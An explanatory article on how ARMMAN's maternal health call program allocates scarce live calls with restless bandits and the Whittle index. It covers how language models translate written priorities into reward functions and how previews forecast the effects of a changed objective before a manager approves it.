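# Previewing how a changed objective would alter an automated allocation before a decision-maker approves it

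## Algorithms that allocate scarce help, and what it means to preview a change

Some services cannot help everyone who might benefit, and some of them now use an algorithm to choose whom to help first. People set the algorithm's objective, and they may later want to change it, for example to give more help to the poorest or the sickest. A preview is a forecast of how that change would affect the allocation, and an expert in the field reviews it before approving the change. In the United States, committees have long studied such forecasts before changing the rules for donor organs. A newer example, whose workings are easier to see, is a telephone health program for mothers in India.

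The nonprofit ARMMAN runs the program, called mMitra, which sends women a recorded voice message every week throughout pregnancy and until the child's first birthday. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *Decisions and Deployment*). Health workers phone some of the women to keep them listening. They explain what the messages are for and fix practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date or a bad time slot. There are never enough workers to phone everyone. The budget was 1,000 calls a week, while the program was enrolling some 20,000 women a month (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*).

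Every week somebody has to choose which women to call, and to do that the program needs an estimate of the difference a call would make to each woman at that point. ARMMAN's research partners began with a model that predicted which women were most likely to drop out. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a model can flag a very large pool of women and gives no way to rank them from one week to the next. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't mean that a call would help, since some women disengage for a week and come back on their own, while others will not come back whatever anyone does.

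### The restless bandit and the Whittle index

The researchers used a *restless bandit* model, in which a planner with a fixed budget chooses whom to help each period while everyone's state keeps changing. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler facing a row of them must decide which arms to pull. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. In mMitra, each mother is an arm and each step is a week.

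A mother is engaged (s = 1) if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds in the past week, and not engaged (s = 0) otherwise. The program either makes her a live call or does not. Four transition probabilities describe her behaviour, one for each combination of current state and action. Each is the chance that she will be engaged next week. The program can make at most K live calls a week across all N mothers.

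The last component is the *reward function*, the formula that scores outcomes. ARMMAN's system used R(s) = s, which gives one point for each mother who is engaged that week, whoever she is, and zero for each mother who is not. The allocation algorithm tries to maximise the expected total score over all mothers and all future weeks, discounting each later week by a factor β below 1.

A *policy* is the rule that decides whom the program serves at each step. People can set one by hand, such as calling everyone in order of enrolment, or derive one by optimising a reward function. Finding the best policy for a restless bandit is infeasible at this scale, because a few thousand mothers with two states each produce an astronomical number of combinations. In practice almost everyone uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which treats each mother separately. Suppose the program received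 a payment, λ, for every week in which it did not call her. It should still make a useful call if the payment is small, but skip the call if the payment is large enough. Her *Whittle index* is the smallest payment at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. The system computes this index for every mother and calls the K mothers with the highest values.

With only two states the definition boils down to a product:

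W(s) = β × (p_call − p_none) × (V(1) − V(0))

Here p_call and p_none are the chances that she will be engaged next week with and without a call. V(1) and V(0) are the discounted totals, including payments, that the program can expect from her if she is engaged and if she is not.

Two invented mothers, Asha and Meera, are not currently engaged, and β is 0.9. Asha has a 10 per cent chance of engaging next week without a call and a 40 per cent chance with one. Meera's chances are 60 per cent without a call and 70 per cent with one, so she would probably come back anyway. Once engaged, either mother has an 80 per cent chance of staying engaged without a call and an 85 per cent chance with one. The indices are about 0.73 for Asha and 0.11 for Meera, so Asha gets the call.

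Suppose that Meera is much poorer, and that the program decides to count her engagement as seven points instead of one. Multiplying a mother's reward by a constant multiplies her index by the same constant, so Meera's index rises to about 0.77 and she gets the call instead of Asha. The call is no more effective for Meera than before, so it now raises the probability of engagement by ten percentage points, instead of the thirty it achieved with Asha. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether seven is the right weight. Changing an objective always involves a trade like this, usually among thousands of people at once.

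The transition probabilities are unknown in practice, so researchers estimate them from past listening records, which contain few live calls to any one woman. Mate and colleagues pooled past participants into 40 clusters with similar behaviour and gave everyone in a cluster the same probabilities. They matched each newcomer to a cluster using what ARMMAN records at enrolment, including her age, education, income and whose phone she uses. Income and education therefore affected who got a call even though the reward function ignored them, because they helped predict how a woman would respond. This system first made the predictions as accurate as possible, then computed the indices. A later version used *decision-focused learning*, which trains the predictive model directly on how well the resulting choice of calls would have scored on past data.

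### What SAHELI did, and what its trials tested

Mate and colleagues first tested the system in the field before it was deployed as SAHELI, Hindi for a female friend. They randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three nearly equal groups and followed them for seven weeks from 26 April 2021. In one group, ARMMAN called the roughly 225 women a week whom the Whittle index ranked highest. In the round-robin group, it made the same number of calls in order of enrolment. It initiated no calls to the third group. The outcome was engagement drops, the net number of weeks of engagement a group lost from its starting level.

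The group without calls lost 1,944. The bandit's calls prevented 622 of these, or 32 per cent (p = 0.044), while the round-robin calls prevented 101, or 5.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.740). The first week's choices partly explain the gap. All the bandit's calls went to women who were not engaged, against 64 per cent of the round-robin calls, and by week seven 31.2 per cent of those women had become engaged, against 13.7 per cent for round robin. But the direct comparison between the two methods (p = 0.098) misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the algorithm over a simple list is decent, but somewhat weaker than the headline percentages suggest.

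A further trial compared the two ways of learning the probabilities in three groups of 3,000 women. Each of the two treated groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The 2026 account by Verma and colleagues reports 1,765 drops in the group without calls. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, about 31 per cent of that number, and the two-stage method prevented 181, about 10 per cent. The two-stage method had achieved 32 per cent in the 2021 trial, so the benefit evidently varies a good deal between cohorts and set-ups.

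Standard significance tests may be unreliable for both trials. They assume that whether one woman gets a call doesn't depend on who else is in her group, but it does, because calls are limited. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) developed a sounder method, which compares the women the policy selected with the women it *would have* selected in the control group. They applied an extended version to the trial of decision-focused learning, and the earlier conclusions held. For the 2021 trial, *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) estimated 815 prevented drops, compared with the original 622.

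SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022. Each week it produced a list of women, and an app divided the list among health workers, who tried each number up to three times. The software had no part in the conversation. Verma and colleagues (2023) compared 5,000 women in the program with 5,000 from whom ARMMAN withheld live calls, and found 30.5 per cent fewer drops in the program group over 12 weeks. The project had reached more than 350,000 mothers when it ended in the summer of 2025.

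In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra listening changed what mothers knew and did. They enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and randomised each cohort into a treated arm and a control arm. Health workers made the calls between February and April 2024. Interviewers who did not know which arm a woman belonged to later put 23 questions to 701 treated women and 850 controls. In the first two cohorts, 30.6 per cent of treated mothers were still taking calcium after delivery, against 24.4 per cent of controls (p = 0.041). For iron the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent, a difference the researchers report as significant although the p-value is 0.098. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its women already listening more.

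The clearest result concerned the baby's weight at birth (83.6 against 76.6 per cent, p = 0.008). The paper treats it as evidence that mothers knew the weight, but the scoring gave credit for any answer of 2.5 or more, presumably kilograms, so it measured how heavy the baby was. When asked separately whether they knew the weight, 99 per cent of both groups said yes. With this many questions, one would also expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. In addition, the treated women in the survey had all picked up their service call, while the control group was not filtered in this way. The study's evidence is therefore suggestive on health behaviour and considerably stronger on listening.

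In all of these trials, the algorithm's objective was to keep as many women as possible listening. The trials are evidence that calls chosen this way keep women listening. None of them tested a revised objective, so they cannot show how a different reward function would affect the same women.

### Directives, default policies and previews

ARMMAN's staff came to want a different objective. In interviews reported in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they objected that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. R(s) = s does not distinguish between a woman with money, schooling and relatives to ask and a woman who has none of these, even though the first can manage without the messages more easily.

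A *directive* is an instruction, in words or numbers, to change whom or what an allocation favours. Jain and colleagues work through one that moves calls from women with a risk score of 0 or 1 to women with a score of 2 or 3. The score adds one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. A person or program has to turn a directive into a reward function, which an algorithm can then optimise to produce a new policy. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this step and tested the result in simulation. The *default policy* is the one in force before the change, and it is the baseline for judging the new policy.

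A *preview* is a forecast, shown before adoption, of how a proposed objective would change who is served and with what result. In the design by Jain and colleagues, the manager of the service calls reviews which kinds of women have been getting calls and gives a directive. The system learns new rewards from the directive, simulates the coming weeks under both the old and new rewards, and displays the differences in calls and in listening. If the manager approves, the system adopts the new rewards. Otherwise, the manager gives more feedback and the cycle repeats. For the risk directive, the simulated calls shifted strongly toward high-risk women, who listened somewhat more, with some loss of listening among other women.

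*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar comparison on a dashboard. A health worker types a preference, for example to favour older women and women with low incomes, and sees charts of calls and engagement for each social group. The dashboard shows these beside the same charts for a default that "only maximizes engagement for everyone". The demonstration used simulated behaviour, and Jain and colleagues likewise describe their system as not yet ready for deployment.

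A preview shows how a rule not yet in use would affect a whole population. Several other practices also show people what an algorithm is doing and are easily confused with a preview. One is explaining a single decision. A health worker might ask why Asha is on this week's list, and the answer would be her state, her cluster and her index. That answer can be correct without telling the worker how a new reward function would affect women with little schooling in general.

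A field trial deals with populations and gives much better evidence than a preview, because it observes what real women do, while a preview relies on a model's predictions of what they would do. But the 2021 trial took seven weeks and thousands of calls, and a trial exposes people to the new rule before anyone knows whether the rule is any good. A preview takes some computing time and can be run again for every wording of a directive, but it inherits any errors in the estimated probabilities.

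Monitoring after launch also uses real data, but it comes late. In the 2023 study of SAHELI, women with little or no formal schooling made up 2.8 per cent of those enrolled and 5.5 per cent of those the system selected for calls. ARMMAN wanted this tilt, but it resulted from the system's predictions and was not specified in the reward function. The researchers confirmed it only in retrospect. Had the tilt gone the other way, the same check would have found the problem after the calls had gone to other women.

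The preview is attractive because it comes before anyone has lost a call. Jain and colleagues use it for that reason. They note that an expert might give an incorrect directive, and write that "to safeguard against that, we rely on the what-if analysis". Their experiments measured how the new rewards behaved in simulation, but did not test whether a manager would reject a bad change after seeing the charts.

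Showing an expert the forecast might stop bad changes, because the manager knows the women and the district and may spot a loss that no programmer would think to look for. But the forecast has to be roughly right, the damage has to show up in one of the categories on the screen, and the manager has to notice it and be willing to say no. In this design, the manager also gave the directive. If the charts show calls moving to exactly the group the directive named, the change will look like a success even if naming that group was a mistake.

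## How a written priority becomes a reward function, and how it can be mistaken

A manager can ask in one sentence for more calls to women who do not own a phone, but the allocation algorithm needs a formula. Writing that formula by hand is slow, because the effect of a weight on the call list depends on everyone else's index. For a similar planning problem, *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes turning nuanced advice into exact rewards as a practical bottleneck. Behari and colleagues automated this step with their Decision-Language Model (DLM). Later work on ARMMAN's calls uses DLM as a baseline.

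### From a sentence to a policy

A person has to supply only the directive. The DLM places it in a longer prompt that lists the 43 features recorded for each mother and explains how to refer to them in code. Nearly all are yes-or-no, such as whether she is between 21 and 30, whether she speaks Marathi, and whether her husband owns the phone. The researchers hid seven sensitive features.

The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, replies with one line of Python. One of the directives was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". A candidate reward function for it, in plainer notation, was

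R = 0.1 × s + 2 × s × (aged 41–50 or aged 51–60)

An engaged week (s = 1) is therefore worth 2.1 points for a woman over 40 and 0.1 points for anyone else.

The model writes two candidates in each round. For each one the system trains a policy by reinforcement learning: a neural network tries out calls on simulated mothers and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The system then simulates the finished policy and works out a *feature distribution*, a breakdown of good outcomes by trait. For each group g it computes

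share(g) = engaged weeks of women in g ÷ engaged weeks of all women

Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 31.65 per cent of all engaged weeks under the candidate above, and 28.17 per cent under a rival that favoured everyone over 30. The system passes both breakdowns to the language model as text, together with the original directive, and asks which reward function is best. Here the model chose the one for women over 40. The system then adds the chosen function to the next prompt as an example to improve on, and the cycle repeats. Behari and colleagues call this *reflection*, and ran it for two rounds in their test.

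The breakdown, which a language model reads in the DLM, is the same kind of information a preview would show a manager.

### What the scores measure

Behari and colleagues tried the DLM on 16 directives. The simulated women came from the records of 7,668 mothers in a seven-week ARMMAN study in 2022. For each directive the researchers wrote a reference reward, which the language model never saw and which stood in for what the directive's author really wanted. They then scored every policy by how much of this reference reward it earned:

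normalised score = (R − R_random) ÷ (R_reference − R_random)

R is the policy's total reward, R_random is the total from calling women at random, and R_reference is the total from a policy trained directly on the reference reward. If random calling gets 100 points and the reference policy gets 200, a policy that gets 193 scores 0.93. A policy that does worse than random calling scores below zero. Making no calls scored −0.06 on average.

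The researchers repeated each test with 200 random seeds, sampling 48 mothers for each seed. The DLM averaged 0.93 with reflection and 0.87 without it, compared with 0.57 for the default reward, which counts every woman equally. The full results in the paper's appendix average 0.92 and 0.85, but the difference is too small to matter. Reflection significantly improved the score on 8 of the 16 directives, and the DLM with reflection beat the default on all 16. The worst result was for women with little education, where the score fell from 0.78 to 0.74 after reflection.

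A language model can turn a short English instruction into a formula that shifts a simulated allocation roughly as the researchers intended, but it is harder to tell how faithfully the formula follows the words. All 16 directives ask for a slight preference, yet every reference reward gives 2.1 points to the favoured group and 0.1 to everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. The sample prompt that Behari and colleagues print also contains a worked example with the same two constants, 0.1 and 2, so some of the DLM's agreement with the reference rewards may come from copying. When the DLM did apply only a slight preference, as in one final reward that weighted the oldest women 1.2 to 1, it moved away from the reference.

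The figures for single directives are also imprecise. Two of the 16 directives have the same reference reward, so the default policy should score the same on both. It scored 0.50 on one and 0.64 on the other, with standard errors of about 0.1. The averages over all 16 are much more precise.

### A directive the loop could not settle

Those two directives make a useful pair. One plainly asks for a slight preference for women who do not own their phone. The other, which the paper labels "Technically Challenged", asks the model to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone that could indicate 'at-risk' beneficiaries". The researchers meant the same women by both. For the vaguer one, the paper prints these reward functions:

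- Reference: 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone or family's phone)
- Without reflection: 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate or husband's phone or evening call slot)
- With reflection: 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone and registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre)

The two guesses in the attempt without reflection are reasonable, since a woman who cannot read may well have trouble with a phone, and one who can only take calls in the evening is harder to reach. The version with reflection drops both guesses and adds a condition about registration, which probably excludes nobody because the three registration channels in the paper's sample outputs cover every woman. Its serious error is omitting "family's phone". A woman who borrows her mother-in-law's phone now counts for 0.1, while one who borrows her husband's counts for 2.1, though the directive was meant for both.

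Another run on the same directive, logged in full in the paper, suggests why reflection did not help. One candidate favoured women aged 31 to 50 who did not own their phone. The other gave every woman one point and added five if she was 20 or younger, four if she was 21 to 30, three if she spoke Gujarati and two if the phone belonged to her family. The two candidates define "technically challenged" very differently, but their breakdowns are nearly the same.

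| Share of engaged weeks | Favouring non-owners aged 31–50 | Favouring mainly younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Woman owns the phone | 34.69% | 33.76% |
| Husband owns it | 31.75% | 32.50% |
| Family owns it | 33.56% | 33.74% |
| Aged 21–30 | 84.35% | 84.78% |

The language model chose the formula for younger women. Behari and colleagues count this as a failure of reflection because the formula uses only one of the two relevant features. The choice was defensible on the numbers alone, since women without their own phone had a slightly larger share under it (66.2 against 65.3 per cent). But gaps of a point or less are a poor guide, and the model could not have learned from any breakdown that "technical challenges" meant phone ownership.

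The problem was not visible in the score, which rose from 0.79 to 0.92 with reflection on this directive, even though on average only 4 to 6 per cent of the features in the generated rewards also appeared in the reference. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model found other features that correlate with phone ownership. Results for the plainly worded directive were similar, with 7 to 11 per cent of features matching and a final score of 0.97. Part of that mismatch may be an artefact, since a formula that favours women for whom "owns the phone" is false picks out the right people with a feature the reference never uses. A high score means only that the policy did well by the reference in these samples. A formula that relies on a correlation between traits could do much worse in a district where those traits are not correlated.

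Behari and colleagues conclude that ambiguous directives may need human input. They write that in any deployment, health experts should monitor the group breakdowns and intervene on proposed policies. *Decision Language Model*, a poster on the same work by Behari, Zhang and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that the system "ensures health experts can monitor outcomes and intervene". The study did not test this. It had no human participants, and in every run only a language model read the breakdowns, so the experiments don't show whether a health worker would have spotted the missing "family's phone".

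### Training a model to write the reward directly

The DLM must simulate its candidate reward functions for every new directive, which takes longer as the number of women grows. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, moved most of that work to an earlier stage. They *fine-tuned* a small open model (trained it further) on examples of better and worse reward functions, so that it could turn a directive into a reward function in one pass. A non-profit could run such a model itself, without sending sensitive records to an outside company.

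Deciding which examples are better is hard. Kim and colleagues point out that a reward function "cannot be assessed in isolation", because its quality depends on the policy it produces. Comparing two reward functions means inferring their effects on thousands of women, then judging which outcome better fits a purpose that is often vague. The researchers left this to another language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each of 190 directives, it wrote 20 candidate rewards. The researchers simulated the policy for each candidate, and the model then chose the better candidate in each of 50 pairs. They had it judge every pair ten times to estimate its uncertainty. Health workers made none of the resulting 9,500 comparisons.

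Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard way to train on such pairs, can make a model overconfident when the comparisons are unreliable. The researchers' variant, DPO-PRO, allows for this. Let q be the probability that the judge prefers the first formula. DPO-PRO replaces q with the value least favourable to the model's current opinion, within the limits

q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of caution. Take ρ = 0.1 and suppose the model already leans toward the first formula. If the judge chose it nine times out of ten, training uses about 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the lesson survives. If the judge chose it six times out of ten, training uses about 0.45, and the model learns not to commit itself. A unanimous verdict stays as it is.

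In a simulation with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, Kim and colleagues scored the methods on Behari and colleagues' reference rewards. The DLM, running on the newer Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073 points. Plain DPO earned 5,465, and DPO-PRO earned between 5,531 and 5,797, depending on ρ. DPO-PRO's best score was within 5 per cent of the DLM's, at a small fraction of the running cost.

The researchers then flipped each preference in the training comparisons with a probability of 30 per cent, and every fine-tuned model did better. They suggest that the judge's comparisons were already very noisy and that the extra noise kept the models from memorising them. If so, the judge did not reliably identify the better reward function.

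Experiments with a larger model point to the same weakness. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how often a language model preferred the new policy to the one from the training data. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0 per cent of the time and DPO-PRO 35.3 per cent. With added noise, plain DPO fell to 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9 per cent. Caution improves results when the comparisons are bad but worsens them when they are good, and it is hard to tell which kind a program has.

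The DLM produces a group breakdown while working out its answer, but a fine-tuned model produces only a formula. A program that used a fine-tuned model would therefore have to simulate the new policy separately before anyone could preview its effects.

### The ways a directive can be mistaken

Here, a directive is *mistaken* if adopting it would produce an allocation that its author would reject once they understood it. The mistake may be in the wording, the translation into a formula, or the wish itself.

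Ambiguous wording is the most obvious source of mistakes, and a small word like "and" can matter as much as a vague one. A health worker who asks for priority for "low-income and older women" may mean women who are both or women who are either. The two readings give different formulas and different call lists. Even when the DLM's rewards contained all the right features, they combined those features in the same way as the reference only 62 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the directive.

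*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should act without asking if one action is acceptable under every possible reading, and otherwise ask the question that would resolve the ambiguity. For ARMMAN, that would mean computing the call list under each reading and going back to the manager only if the lists conflict. Current models are good at noticing when they need to ask. On 4,320 tasks, some of them about allocating objects, GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.57 per cent of the time, and 303 of its 321 failures came on tasks where it could have acted without asking. But in these tasks the possible readings were limited and known in advance. Nobody has such a list for "technical challenges in reaching the phone", and even a better model could not work out what was meant from a sentence that does not specify it.

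A reward can also rest on the wrong features. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this an ontological error, in which the formula and the true objective use different measurements to capture the same idea. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the directive was "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries". The model trained with plain DPO produced a reward with one point for every engaged woman, three more for the right ages, two more for little schooling and one more for a low income, although the directive mentioned only age. Under this formula, an engaged middle-aged woman with little schooling and a low income scores four points, the same as an engaged young woman who is well educated and better off. The reward from DPO-PRO left out income but kept the bonus for little schooling.

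People make this kind of error too. One of Behari and colleagues' directives asks the model to prioritise "impoverished younger mothers" and to identify them by age and education, even though the records include income. The data may also be misleading. The reference reward for the oldest women favours those aged 51 to 60, who accounted for more than a quarter of all engaged weeks in one sample of 48. Very few women are pregnant at that age, so the age label may be wrong, in which case a reward that used it would favour some other group.

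A reward function can use the right features and still give them the wrong weights. Asha's index was 0.73, and that of Meera, who is poorer, was 0.11. If "slightly favour poor women" means a weight of 1.2, Meera's index rises to 0.13 and Asha still gets the call. With the 21 to 1 ratio in the reference rewards, Meera's index rises to about 2.3, far above Asha's. At that ratio, a favoured woman gets the call even if it would help her listening only a twentieth as much as it would help that of a woman who isn't favoured. Few people who write "slightly" mean a preference that strong. But weights matter only through the ranking, so a badly chosen weight can do no harm if it leaves the same women at the top.

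Priorities may conflict even when each of them is clear. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studied directives that favour two groups at once, such as older women and women with low incomes. If few women belong to both groups, calling more women in one group usually means calling fewer in the other, and the directive does not specify how to divide the calls. The study found that the DLM struck the balance unpredictably and could clearly favour one group. In many other cases, it chose a reward when it had already written one that was better for one group and no worse for the other. The study's own system, the Social Choice Language Model, makes the user choose a rule for the trade-off. A priority may also conflict with the interests of people the directive never mentions. When the DLM favoured women with low incomes, highly educated women listened less. This is an *unintended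 shift*, a change for groups outside the directive, and whoever wrote the directive may or may not mind it.

Verma and colleagues warn that favouring a group that gains little from the help on offer can sharply reduce the total benefit. This is a real risk because need is easily confused with benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an unemployment program that predicted how long people would stay out of work, but the predictions were generally unrelated to who gained from its services. Xiong and Tambe, in *VORTEX*, warn that rewards written from stated preferences may sacrifice what the system was built to do, so their method adds the preference to the existing objective instead of replacing it. The DLM's reference rewards barely keep the original objective, which appears only as the 0.1.

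Finally, the formula may match the author's request exactly, but the request may be a bad idea. Suppose a manager asks for more calls to women who own their phones, because those calls are more likely to get through. The request is clear, and the formula uses the right feature and the weight the manager intended. More calls do get through, but women who share a phone, who were already the hardest to keep in the program, drop out in larger numbers. A more accurate translation would not prevent this, so the manager has to see what the request would lead to.

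### An author who sees the harm and still wants the change

Suppose the manager gives Meera's group seven times the weight, knows that fewer women will listen as a result, and approves the change anyway. This directive is not mistaken under the definition above, however large the loss.

A reviewer who blocks a considered choice between defensible aims overrules its author's values, and it seems misleading to count that as catching an error. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) discusses a large trial of an intensive anti-poverty program in which the poorest participants seemed to gain the least lasting income. A planner might still put them first on humanitarian grounds. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026), a study of China's Dibao social assistance, similarly distinguishes protecting the households in greatest hardship now from helping those most likely to leave poverty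 for good. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds large potential gains from helping those who would benefit most, if programs could predict who they are, but grants that aiming directly at vulnerability may be more appropriate for policymakers who do not judge only by results.

Under this definition, a directive that reflects its author's prejudice does not count as mistaken if the author accepts its effects. A manager might direct calls to women from the manager's own language community, see that everyone else loses, and be content. The directive is wrong, but the manager understands what it does, so a forecast will not help. The remedy is to limit who may give directives, or to let somebody else refuse them. Widening the definition to cover such cases would make "mistaken" mean little more than "somebody objects", and people would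 have to use previews to settle disputes about fairness as well as to learn facts.

For the same reason, "if they understood it" has to mean understanding the facts about who would get calls, who would lose them, and how listening would change. Otherwise anyone who disagreed with the author could claim that the author had not understood. Even with that limit, the same formula can be a mistake when one manager asks for it and a sound choice when another does, and nobody can tell which from the code alone. Behari and colleagues could score their rewards because they had written down in advance what each directive was supposed to mean. A working program has to learn that from the person who gave the directive.

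## How the forecast is computed

Computing a preview takes four steps:

1. Fix the population, everyone's starting state, the number of calls a week and the number of weeks.
2. Derive one policy from the old reward function and another from the new one.
3. Simulate both policies, recording who gets calls and who listens.
4. Subtract the old results from the new ones, group by group.

The first step keeps the budget and the women the same in both simulations. If either changed, nobody could tell how much of the difference between their results came from the new objective.

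### The computation in PRIORITY2REWARD

PRIORITY2REWARD, the dashboard that Verma and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, makes this comparison for 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The mothers' records come from an ARMMAN study in January 2022. When a health worker types a preference, Gemini Pro writes four candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the program computes every mother's Whittle index, gives simulated calls to the 210 mothers with the highest values, and draws each mother's next state at random from her transition probabilities. For example, a mother with a 40 per cent chance of engaging after a call is marked as engaged in about four of every ten such draws. The program simulates all 12 weeks this way, repeats the simulation 10 times, and averages the results. Across the four candidates, it simulates about a million weeks of individual behaviour. Gemini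 Pro then picks the candidate for the dashboard to show.

The forecast has to be fast, because a health worker will not wait hours for it. The original DLM trained a neural network for every candidate, and Verma and colleagues found that this could not handle more than a few hundred mothers. They replaced it with the Whittle index, which a computer can find by *binary search*. The computer tries a payment for not calling, raises it if a call is still worth making, lowers it if not, and halves the range of possible payments each time.

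They also stored (cached) every index the program computed. A mother's index depends only on her transition probabilities and the rewards for her two states. Candidate formulas that look different in code often give most mothers the same rewards, so the program can look up their indices instead of recomputing them. Together, the two changes made the search for reward functions about five times faster. In *Balancing Act*, which used the same numbers of mothers, calls and weeks, Verma and colleagues generated 360 candidates in roughly three hours on an ordinary computer, or about 30 seconds each. Most of the delay came from limits on how often they could query the language model.

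The simulation's call budget, discount factor and calling rules affect how its forecast should be read. A budget of 210 calls for 2,100 mothers reaches 10 per cent of them a week, while in the 2021 trial ARMMAN called about 3 per cent of the bandit group. With more calls to redistribute, a change of objective can shift more listening. *Balancing Act* also discounts its forecasts by a factor of 0.9 a week, so an engaged week at the end of the 12 counts for less than a third of one at the start. The forecast therefore understates the gains of a group that benefits late. Mate and colleagues had to allow for ARMMAN's limit of one call to each woman within a set number of weeks. A simulation without that limit could keep calling the same women, which the program would not do.

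### A small example

Suppose a program has 1,000 mothers and 100 calls to make, and its objective covers only the following week. Four hundred of the mothers have low incomes, and each of them has a 30 per cent chance of engaging without a call. A call adds 10 percentage points. The other 600 each have a 50 per cent chance without a call, and a call adds 20 points.

With equal weights, a call to a low-income mother is worth 0.1 points of reward and a call to anyone else is worth 0.2, so all 100 calls go to the others. The forecast is that 120 low-income mothers (400 × 0.3) and 320 of the others (500 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.7) will engage.

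Suppose a manager asks for some preference for low-income mothers, and the new reward function gives each of them a weight of 1.5. A call to one of them is then worth 0.15, which is still less than the 0.2 for the other group, so the allocation doesn't change. The two groups tie at a weight of 2, and above that every call moves to low-income mothers.

| | Weight of 1 or 1.5 | Any weight above 2 | Change |
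|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to low-income mothers | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Calls to other mothers | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Low-income mothers engaged | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| Other mothers engaged | 320 | 300 | −20 |
| All mothers engaged | 440 | 430 | −10 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 1.9 moves no calls, raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 moves every call, and raising it from 2.1 to 21 has no further effect. As with Asha and Meera, a call moves only when the ranking changes. A manager who sees no change at 1.5 may reasonably conclude that the directive was too weak and ask for 2.5, without any warning that this will move every call.

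The jump is abrupt because everyone in a group responds to a call in the same way. If the effect of a call varied smoothly from woman to woman, the calls would move a few at a time. ARMMAN's system was between these two cases. Its 40 clusters and two states gave only 80 possible index values, so large blocks of women had the same priority. In the first week of the 2021 trial, all the bandit's calls went to women in four clusters, including 60 women from a single cluster. Changing a weight can leave such a call list the same until one whole block passes another in priority.

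Jain and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to write a reward by hand. They gave low-risk mothers 0.3 points a week whether or not they listened, and high-risk mothers one point for listening and none otherwise, so a call to a low-risk mother could gain nothing. In a simulation of 2,127 mothers with 71 calls a week for 10 weeks, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with seven under the rewards that their own method learned. The hand-written reward had raised the priority of all the high-risk mothers together without changing the order among them, and the ones near the top probably used up the calls. Few people would have guessed this from the formula, which might seem to spread the calls out among high-risk mothers.

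The example also shows why both policies should be compared on a measure that doesn't depend on the reward function. Suppose the weight is 3 and a preview reports the total reward under the new function. The old policy scores 680 (3 × 120 + 320) and the new one 690 (3 × 130 + 300), so the change looks like an improvement even though 10 fewer mothers engage. The new policy will nearly always score higher on the new function because it was designed to score well on it. *Balancing Act* avoids this problem by counting each engaged week as one, whichever reward function produced the policy.

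### Simulation, replay and off-policy evaluation

A simulation of mMitra assumes that the estimated transition probabilities are right and will stay the same when different women get the calls. Any simulator also needs a model of every outcome the preview reports, and some outcomes have no good model. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses US transplant data, considers it still unknown whether simulations of kidney and pancreas allocation can credibly predict how many donated organs would be used.

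*Replay* ranks past cases again under the new rule and reports who would have come first. In the example above, a replay would show all 100 calls moving to low-income mothers once the weight passed 2. Replay needs no estimate of how patients or mothers respond to being served, unless the ranking itself uses one, as the Whittle index does.

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) previews rule changes using match runs, the ranked lists of candidates for each donated organ. It describes the analysis as simple and quick, and recommends it for spotting problems before a full simulation. One example covers patients whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor. The most extreme group had a median place on the list of 2 under one rule and between 52 and 62 under four others.

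Replay assumes that the new rule would have met the same cases as the old one. This holds for the first decision but becomes less accurate with each later one. If the new rule had given a patient a kidney in January, that patient would not have been on the list in February, but a replay leaves the patient there. A mother who got a call in the first week might have been engaged by the second, which would have changed her index. Replay also shows only who would have been given priority, not whether the surgeon would have accepted the organ or the mother would have listened.

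Some simulators reuse part of the historical record, as replay does, so that they have less to estimate. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), built for the organisation that allocates organs across eight European countries, keeps the real dates on which donors appeared and patients' conditions changed. It simulates only events that the new rule could have changed or that depend on chance, such as whether an offer is accepted and whether a patient later returns to the list.

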